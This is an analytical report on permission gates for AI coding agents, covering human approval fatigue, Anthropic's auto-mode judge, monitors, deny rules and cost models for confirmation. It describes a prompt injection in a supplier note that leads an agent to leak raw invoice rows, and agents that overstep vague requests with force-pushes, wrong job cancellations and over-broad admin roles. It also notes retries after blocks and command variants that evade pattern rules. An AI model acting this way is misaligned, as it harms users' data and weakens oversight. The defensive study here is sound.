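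There are other reasons not to take 13.6 percent as a general figure. Anthropic sells the product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so people may catch more dangerous actions on their own computers. Anthropic gives no rate of false blocks for this study, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

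Anthropic also looked at real sessions, where people were guarding their own work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users had chosen the mode themselves. If they preferred manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods caught dangerous actions equally well.

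### When people write their own rules

Yan tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds on everyday tasks. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

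One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
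| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Testing several differences at once makes it more likely that one will appear by chance, so Yan also applied a stricter standard to correct for this. Only the difference between the rules and per-action approval met that standard.

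The rules worked poorly mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most overreach actions triggered a prompt, and participants approved 133 of the 199 they saw. "Allow" rules let another 15 run automatically, and "never" rules blocked 31.

It isn't clear why these participants approved 67 percent of the overreach they saw, when people who were asked to confirm every action approved 40 percent. Part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts. For example, ten participants had ruled out all access to private information, so they never got the chance to refuse it when prompted. But that can't explain the lower total in the table, because the total includes actions that "never" rules blocked.

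A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreach actions without blocking any necessary ones, because no assigned task needed that information. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. But they didn't know what tasks were coming, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions in other categories.

Automated review had a more limited role here than in Anthropic's study. The model could only allow an action or pass it on to a person, and it passed on all seven overreach actions, so people did all the blocking in that group too. The model contributed by removing eight prompts about harmless actions.

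The participants had no money or messages of their own at stake, and Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment. In the original random sample, the difference from per-action approval was similar, at 25.0 points, although only 16 people in that sample had set rules.

Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach because nobody had requested it, but 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed the call, and some may have been glad of it. Answers given before the task are better evidence. Participants in the rules group approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have just gone along with the request. People in all three groups reported feeling equally in control, so an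 operator can't use that feeling to judge how much overreach gets through.

### The invoice problem

Some dangerous requests look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

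The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file is forbidden only because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier, which makes this a cumulative violation. A person who sees only the last request cannot recognise the violation.

The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Each of four prompts was shown to 20 volunteers. The most elaborate prompt quoted the user's original restriction and summarized the consequence of approving the request, which was that the agent would transfer an attachment drawn from raw invoice rows to the auditor. The prompt did not indicate whether the transfer broke the restriction. Reviewers could check the summary by opening the records behind it.

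| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The value of the summary is less certain, because the log in the third row already contained every fact in the summary. After adjustment, reviewers with the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests than those with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the summary may have made no difference. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 malicious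 requests with either prompt.

The task also differs from ordinary work because half the requests were malicious. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers refuse harmless ones as often as they did with the summary, they will refuse about 140 harmless requests for every dangerous one they see. People who want to finish their work would probably start approving more, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

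Volunteers always saw a correct summary. In practice, software has to work out an action's consequence, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, without reviewers. The monitor records which data each file came from and treats any new file the agent writes as possibly containing anything from its inputs. At 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, the monitor raised the alarm 107 times (89.2 percent), missed seven violations, and reported six times that it lacked the evidence to decide. It also raised five false alarms at 120 harmless points.

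The researchers then let the monitor block actions itself. With two small open models as agents, this reduced the number of malicious runs with a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. The scenarios differed from the volunteers', but the result suggests that when the monitor has complete records, letting it block a violation is safer than showing its findings to a person who may approve the action anyway. The researchers suggest sending people the cases the monitor can't decide, with a statement of what evidence is missing.

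### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it.

Let $d$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $m$ the share of dangerous actions that people approve, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that they reject. The overall approval rate is

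$$A = (1-d)(1-f) + d\,m.$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3 percent of the harmless actions, perhaps because they prefer another method. They would approve 96.9 percent of all prompts if they caught every dangerous action and 97.0 percent if they caught none, so the company's records would look almost identical in both cases. To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers have to plant dangerous requests, as they did in the experiments above.

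The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts a task, so they read some requests closely enough to object. But people can object to a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as a clumsy design. They have far fewer reasons to object to a routine command, so some of the gap between 3 and 39 percent would exist even if they read plans and commands equally carefully.

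Many users also switch prompts off, and a better prompt can't help when it isn't shown. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules cover every Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

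Users may still be supervising their agents despite these figures. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of answering each question, which can let them catch an agent that is slowly going wrong but not a deletion that takes nine seconds.

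### What developers say they do

Surveys give some idea of how people respond to permission requests, although people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

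In the same survey, 77 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which 86 percent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People may be more careful with their own machines, or they may overestimate how often they notice dangerous requests.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61 percent, among those who carefully check the code an agent writes. Code review can't make up for careless approval, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

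Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and also grow more casual. Training that consists only of frightening examples therefore seems unlikely to be enough.

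In the survey, developers who inspect diffs, which show which lines changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems, or access to secrets and personal data without scrutiny. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs causes this caution, but a diff gives the reviewer something definite to check, which the text of a command often does not.

### Why people approve the wrong thing

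Researchers studied inattentive approval long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Felt and others, which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate.

Repetition makes this worse through habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. Salerno and colleagues summarise research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue when it happens with agents. If the last hundred prompts were harmless, a user can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too, and reading it takes time. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who complained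 of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

Even a fresh and attentive reviewer can miss a dangerous action when the prompt doesn't show what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, the usual command for this job. What `make clean` deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can be safe in one folder and destructive in another, and a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which.

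A separate problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for evidence against it. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, according to research that Wu and colleagues cite. Developers are usually doing other things while they let an agent work in the background.

Better prompts could make automation bias worse, because a reviewer who reads a clear explanation of the consequence may stop checking the records behind it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and they propose a further study with deliberately incorrect summaries. They also cite an experiment in which a new way of displaying an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but gave them false confidence.

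These causes need different remedies. An operator can reduce habituation by asking less often, but if a prompt shows only `python3 setup.py`, the user still can't tell what the script will do. Describing the script's effects helps, but the prompt then takes longer to read, and people will skip it if it appears fifty times a day.

### Which confirmations are worth asking for

Detailed prompts have to be rare because they take too long to read often. At the 33 seconds each took in Hossain and colleagues' study, reading 100 consequence summaries a day would take 55 minutes. Few people would keep that up, so the gate has to handle most actions without asking, by allowing those that are harmless or easy to undo and blocking those that a rule can clearly forbid.

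There is less direct evidence that people decide better when they see fewer prompts. The decline in Anthropic's study suggests it, but Yan's participants blocked no more overreach when automated review reduced their prompts from 18 to 10. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter. Testing this would require giving people the same dangerous requests among different numbers of harmless ones, which none of the three studies did.

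The evidence for showing exact details is stronger. In Hossain and colleagues' study, approvals of malicious requests fell from 55.0 to 32.5 percent when the prompt included the precise action, the user's own restriction and the relevant history. The size of the effect is uncertain, with 20 people per prompt, but it makes sense because reviewers can't object to something the prompt doesn't show.

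An approval should also cover only the action the person saw. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex asks to change a word in a file and offers not to ask again for `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. The user sees one small edit, but choosing that option could allow many later edits to other files. Hossain and colleagues propose that the gate tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of these change before the action runs.

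Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts if they decide some requests in advance. Yan suggests that a system could detect when a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person and offer a rule that allows messages to that person alone. Messages to anyone new would still need approval. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown in which the user can cancel. Both proposals are untested, and the countdown would protect only users who are watching.

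Confirmation remains useful for a few important decisions. Anthropic reported that its check outperformed people, but it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment doesn't show that users would do this well, because the testers saw ordinary prompts during routine work. That is very different from reviewing one request a week, with time to read it and a clear account of what will happen, which none of the three experiments tested.

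To show the consequence of an action, a confirmation prompt must also come from a system that can determine that consequence. At PocketOS, a gate on the developer's computer could have displayed the agent's web request and the volume's identifier, and a tired developer might still have approved the request. A useful prompt would have had to come from Railway, which could look up what the identifier referred to.

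## Can a second model do the checking?

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The check is a judge model. In Claude Code's auto mode, it makes most of the decisions that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283.

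### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the judge. Fixed rules allow read-only tools, and they allow edits to files inside the project folder because users can review those edits with version control. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python program.

Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The judge starts with a fast filter, which answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the judge reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second step rarely runs.

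The judge has a written list of more than 20 things to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logs, along with some exceptions. It also decides whether the user authorised the action, using the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something, and the outputs because they are where an attacker's text usually appears. When the company tried including both, the judge did worse on overeager actions. A version that read only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

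When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job. If the judge blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user, or ends the session if no user is present.

### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the complete judge.

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Complete judge |
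|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step reduces false blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

The figure for false blocks is fairly precise, at least for Anthropic's own staff. The 17 percent is not, because it represents about nine misses. By the usual 95 percent standard, a true miss rate $p$ is compatible with nine misses in 52 if

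$$\left|\frac{9}{52}-p\right| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{52}}.$$

Solving for $p$ shows that the judge might miss anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent of overeager actions. The miss rate could also be higher on new cases than on the overeager actions in the test, because Anthropic used those same actions to tune the filter and to choose between designs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The judge identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the vague request as permission for it. It may also treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's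 instructions, but the losses outweighed the gains in every version it tried.

Giving the judge more information helped it catch a different set of dangerous actions. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by telling the judge more about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The judge then missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent. The second test included some attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

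### What the production figures compare

Among real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of those under manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose the mode themselves and because the safety systems may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates.

The published difference could appear even if the two modes were equally harmful. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each group contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of those. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3 percent. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look suspicious, the rate is 2.4 percent. Anthropic could settle this by reporting harm as a share of all sessions,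 which its post does not do.

The same post reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to prevent.

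### Vague requests in an independent test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests like those that lead to its typical miss. They wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel jobs on a cluster, restart services or delete stored files, and varied how precisely each one named its target. Each request had a fixed list of the items the user had authorised. For instance, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers one job, and other jobs with similar names must not be cancelled.

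The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81 percent). Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which never reach the judge. The judge reviewed 91 unauthorised actions and missed 64 of them (70 percent). It also blocked 22 of 69 harmless actions (32 percent).

The higher figure depends on how the researchers built the simulation. They kept the records of jobs and stored files in the project folder, so an agent could cancel a job or delete a stored file by editing a record. On most real clusters, the job would keep running after such an edit, although some teams keep files in their projects that control live systems. The 70 percent figure better reflects the judge's own performance. Ji and colleagues warn that neither figure can be compared with Anthropic's 17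 percent, because they deliberately put forbidden targets next to permitted ones.

The result still shows a weakness in this design. The judge doesn't receive tool output, so it often can't identify a job's owner. The researchers suspect that it relies on how broad a command is and therefore lets an agent cancel one wrong job more readily than four at once, though part of that pattern came from the mix of tasks. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7 percent without any checks. Anthropic has changed the judge since the test in April 2026.

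### Why fewer misses mean more false blocks

A judge in effect scores how dangerous each action looks and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray uses a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to work out how good this trade-off can get. Let $I$ be everything the judge can know about an action before it runs. For any tolerated miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks stops an action when

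$$\frac{\Pr(I \mid \text{dangerous})}{\Pr(I \mid \text{harmless})}$$

exceeds a threshold, with a random choice in borderline cases if necessary. No other method that uses the same information can do better, and that includes a committee of several judges. A more capable model can come closer to this boundary, but only better information can move it.

The tests in *Shall We Approve?* show how much a judge model depends on the information it is given. In 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A judge that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins, and 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

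The researchers then built Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the judge a short report of its effects. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks, and the judge blocked only 1.0 percent of the safe twins. When the judge had to predict the effects instead of getting a report of them, harm was lower, at 3.9 percent, but the judge still blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

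Under auto mode, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8 percent did, compared with 19.7 percent for an agent with no approval step. But the judge in these runs was an OpenAI model, so the figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's product. The same researchers also built both Caper and the twinned tasks. Caper can preview only effects inside its isolated environment, so it could report that an agent had tried to contact Railway, but not what Railway would have deleted.

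More text doesn't always help, as Anthropic found when it added tool outputs and the agent's explanations. Ray's boundary describes the best possible use of the information, but a real model may use it badly. Anthropic has since added selected facts instead. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the judge now receives a list of what has changed.

Guaranteeing a low miss rate takes many examples of dangerous actions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious, and used half to set each threshold. To guarantee at most 5 percent misses, every judge had to block everything, because with $n$ dangerous examples the method can't guarantee a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$. With only 18 examples, that limit is 5.3 percent, even for a judge that makes no mistakes. At a target of 10 percent, one of the better judges missed only 1 percent of the malicious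 instructions but blocked 78 percent of the harmless ones.

### What the agent does after a block

These error rates treat each action as a separate case, but a block also changes what an agent proposes next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when nothing stops them and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one ends safely, while the agent in the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without a gate look the same for both systems, so an operator has to run the agent with the judge in place to tell them apart.

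Ray did this with a small open model as the agent, using 949 runs per condition. In each run, the agent read data in which an attacker had hidden instructions.

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The strict judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but blocking 78 percent of calls at random would have reduced them to about ten, if each attack depended on one call and the agent never tried again. The lenient judge hardly affected ordinary work, but its reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

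In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict judge and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocks sometimes lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a judge could be due to random variation, if the agent doesn't behave the same way every time. A test on recorded actions could not have found any of them.

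Retries are also why auto mode needs a limit on repeated blocks. If an agent tries three versions of a dangerous action and the judge has an independent 17 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.83^3$, or 43 percent. The real figure should be lower, because a judge that blocks one version will probably block a similar one.

### Risk over a long session

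Let $q$ be the share of an agent's actions that are dangerous, $\beta$ the judge's miss rate and $H$ the number of actions in a session. An action is both dangerous and missed with probability $q\beta$. If actions are independent and blocks don't affect later proposals, the earlier formula for repeated actions gives the chance that at least one dangerous action runs:

$$1-(1-q\beta)^H.$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a session contains 1,000 actions that reach the judge. Anthropic's published rates then give these results.

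| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Chance that a dangerous action runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63% |
| Complete judge | 4 | 16% |
| Filter alone | 85 | 6% |

The judge removes most of the risk, but about 16 percent of sessions still include a dangerous action. Because the miss rate is uncertain, that share could be from 9 to 26 percent. At the 70 percent miss rate that Ji and colleagues measured for ambiguous requests, it would be about 50 percent.

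Nobody has published a value for $q$ in ordinary use, and it could be far below one in 1,000. If it were one in 100,000, the risk would fall to 0.17 percent per session, but a company running 10,000 such sessions a day should still expect a dangerous action in about 17 of them. Many of those actions would do little damage, but the operator has to consider which ones could destroy something irreplaceable, because even 0.17 percent may be too high for those.

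### Is a judge worth having if nobody can verify it?

The best argument for a judge is that permission often depends on context that a rule about commands can't capture. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A rule based only on the action would do no better than chance. One model with seven billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher danger score in 96.7 percent of pairs, but a model with three billion did so in only 56.1 percent.

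Anthropic describes a similar case from its own work. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The judge detected the mismatch between the request and the role. An operator could write a rule against that role, but would have to anticipate the problem, and the rule would also block administrators who need the role.

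The judge's block rate in Anthropic's experiment also stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers' rate fell. Without a judge, many users would switch the checks off. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for those users, but concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The main argument against relying on a judge is that people can't verify the limit it sets. Claude Code can print the judge's rules, but they are ordinary sentences that the model interprets, so reading them isn't enough to tell which commands it will block. An update to the model can also change its decisions while the rules stay the same, so operators have to repeat their tests.

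A judge may also share the agent's errors. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents built on different models consistently overstep when an instruction is vague. When the judge misses an overstep, it has typically made the same mistake of reading a vague request as broad permission. At launch, Anthropic ran the judge on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could act as the agent in auto mode. A request that misleads the agent may well mislead a judge built on the same model.

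This makes tests with planted commands less reassuring. Tests on actions that agents proposed themselves include any errors the agent and the judge share, but tests on commands inserted by researchers can miss them. Anthropic's judge missed 17 percent of real overeager actions, compared with 11 percent of the commands planted in the study with testers and 5.7 percent of the synthetic leaks. The sets contain different kinds of actions, so shared errors may not explain the gap. Testing judges from several developers on the same agent's mistakes would help show whether they do.

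### Fixed denials beneath the judge

Anthropic supplements the judge with fixed rules. *Choose a permission mode* explains that a user's deny rules block matching actions in every mode, including the one that skips all other checks. No mode automatically approves deletions of certain critical folders either. For actions that must never run, Anthropic's configuration guide tells organisations to use a deny rule in centrally managed settings. This rule takes effect before the judge receives the action, and nobody can override it from inside a session.

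The judge also has a "hard deny" category, which covers sending private data outside the organisation. A user's request can't authorise such an action, so the judge can't make its typical mistake about consent. But it can still misjudge whether an action would leak data. A deny rule requires neither judgment, because ordinary software compares the command with a pattern.

Managed deny rules also protect an organisation from its own users' settings, because employees can't remove them. An employee can, however, add an exception that overrides some of the organisation's instructions to the judge, and according to the guide, this combination of instructions and exceptions is "not a hard policy boundary".

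These rules match fixed patterns, so they can miss variants of a command. According to the guide, a rule for commands beginning with `git push` doesn't match a push with an option placed between the two words. The judge reads the whole command and may catch that version. If the agent's credential has no permission to push, the server will refuse both versions.

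## Which actions should be limited or confirmed, and who requires it?

An operator with deny rules, a judge and a confirmation prompt must still decide which should handle each kind of action, and can start by comparing their drawbacks.

### When asking is worth the cost

Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is unwanted, $L$ the loss if an unwanted action runs, $d$ the chance that a reviewer catches it, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the gate never asks, the expected loss per action is $pL$. If it asks, the operator pays $c$ every time and still loses $L$ whenever the reviewer misses an unwanted action. Asking is therefore cheaper when

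$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad\text{which means}\quad p\,d\,L > c.$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is unwanted, asking costs 2 dollars (two minutes of work at 60 dollars an hour), and $d$ is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. If the action could cost 100,000 dollars, asking prevents an expected loss of 13.60 dollars, so it is worthwhile. If the action could cost only 1,000 dollars, the expected loss prevented is 14 cents, so asking isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is a possible loss of about 14,700 dollars.

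The table shows how much expected loss per action, in dollars, asking prevents and how much remains, for this reviewer and for one who catches 90 percent.

| Possible loss | Prevented, $d=0.136$ | Remaining, $d=0.136$ | Prevented, $d=0.9$ | Remaining, $d=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 13.60 | 86.40 | 90.00 | 10.00 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,360 | 8,640 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

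With the better reviewer, asking pays for any possible loss above about 2,200 dollars. A loss of 1,000 dollars still doesn't justify it.

Anthropic's automated check caught nearly 90 percent of the commands in that experiment. If each such check cost one cent, it would be worth running before any action that could lose more than about 11 dollars. But it also leaves less for a person to catch. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. On those figures, asking a person as well is worth the money only if the possible loss is above about 350,000 dollars.

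### When to forbid an action or make it reversible

Even when asking saves money, another option may save more. With the weaker reviewer and a possible loss of 100,000 dollars, each action costs the operator 88.40 dollars on average: 2 dollars for asking and 86.40 in expected losses. If an employee could do the job by hand for 40 dollars and would rarely get it wrong, it would be cheaper to forbid the agent to do it. With the better reviewer the total is 12 dollars, so it is cheaper to have the agent ask first and then do the job.

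The remaining loss grows in proportion to $L$, so if a reviewer sometimes misses, a large enough $L$ makes forbidding the action the better choice. If nobody can put an upper bound on $L$, review is enough only if the reviewer never misses.

Testing the agent more thoroughly doesn't solve this problem either. By the rule of three, after 10,000 clean test runs, $p$ could still be as high as 0.0003. If the possible loss is 100 million dollars, the expected loss could then be 30,000 dollars per action. The operator would need 150 million clean runs to lower that bound to 2 dollars.

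Making the action reversible reduces $L$ itself. Suppose a host delays deletion, as Railway now does, and the owner of the data notices an unwanted deletion in time in 95 percent of cases. If cancelling it costs 100 dollars in disruption and a completed deletion costs 100,000, the average loss from an unwanted deletion is

$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 100{,}000 = 5{,}095 \text{ dollars}.$$

At $p = 0.001$, the expected loss per action is 5.10 dollars without any prompt, compared with 88.40 dollars for a prompt without a delay. The weaker reviewer would save another 69 cents but cost 2 dollars, so the operator can drop the prompt.

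### What the rule leaves out

An operator that counts only its own losses will ask for confirmation too rarely. At PocketOS, the rental firms and their customers bore part of the harm. If a deletion would cost the operator 10,000 dollars and other people 90,000, the benefit of asking is 1.36 dollars to the operator, which is too little to justify asking. The benefit is 13.60 dollars when everyone's losses are counted.

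Reviewers also refuse actions that the user wanted. If they refuse a fraction $f$ of wanted actions, each worth $b$, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)fb.$$

If 3 percent of wanted actions are refused and each is worth 50 dollars, refusals add an average of 1.50 dollars to the 2-dollar cost of asking, for a total of 3.50 dollars. At that cost, a possible loss of 20,000 dollars no longer justifies asking, although it did under the simpler rule.

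The rule also considers each prompt separately and treats $d$ as fixed, although people may catch less as prompts accumulate. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 21 agent products, note that a request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of prompts in one session. Thirty prompts would cost 60 dollars at the rate above and could make the reviewer less likely to catch the one that matters.

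Averaging gives one loss of 100 million dollars the same weight as a thousand losses of 100,000 dollars. If the single loss would bankrupt a company, that company should be stricter than the rule suggests.

### Sorting actions without exact numbers

Few operators know $p$ or $L$ well enough to calculate with them for every action, so published schemes sort actions by easier questions, such as whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do.

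Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a three-stage gate that first blocks actions matching a deny rule, then allows those matching an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. The operator writes the rules by classifying actions by reversibility and impact. If the classes are too coarse, the gate blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they become a burden to maintain. Huang and Zhou also recommend nested limits on files, network access, request rates and budgets, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

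The company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests in a similar way, scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The third criterion roughly corresponds to $d$, which Huang and Zhou's two dimensions leave out. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the resulting tiers.

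| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with a sample audited every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live deployments, security changes, permissions | Nothing |

The last tier matches the calculation for large losses. The first tier looks less safe than Dayos suggests, because an impostor who requests a password reset will also confirm it. The company treats these actions as fully reversible, but resetting the password again can't take back what the impostor has read. The tiers are an example of how to sort actions, but they aren't evidence that the sorting works, because Dayos gives no error rates.

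Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, sorts actions by type of tool instead. By default, it reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command, even though a shell command can do more damage. To compensate, CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, the agent's command saves a compressed copy of a database under a file name that contains the date, and the explanation describes this as "a read-only operation". The command only reads the database, but a second run on the same day would overwrite the first copy, so even a clear explanation can leave out the effect on the backup.

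### What Singapore advises

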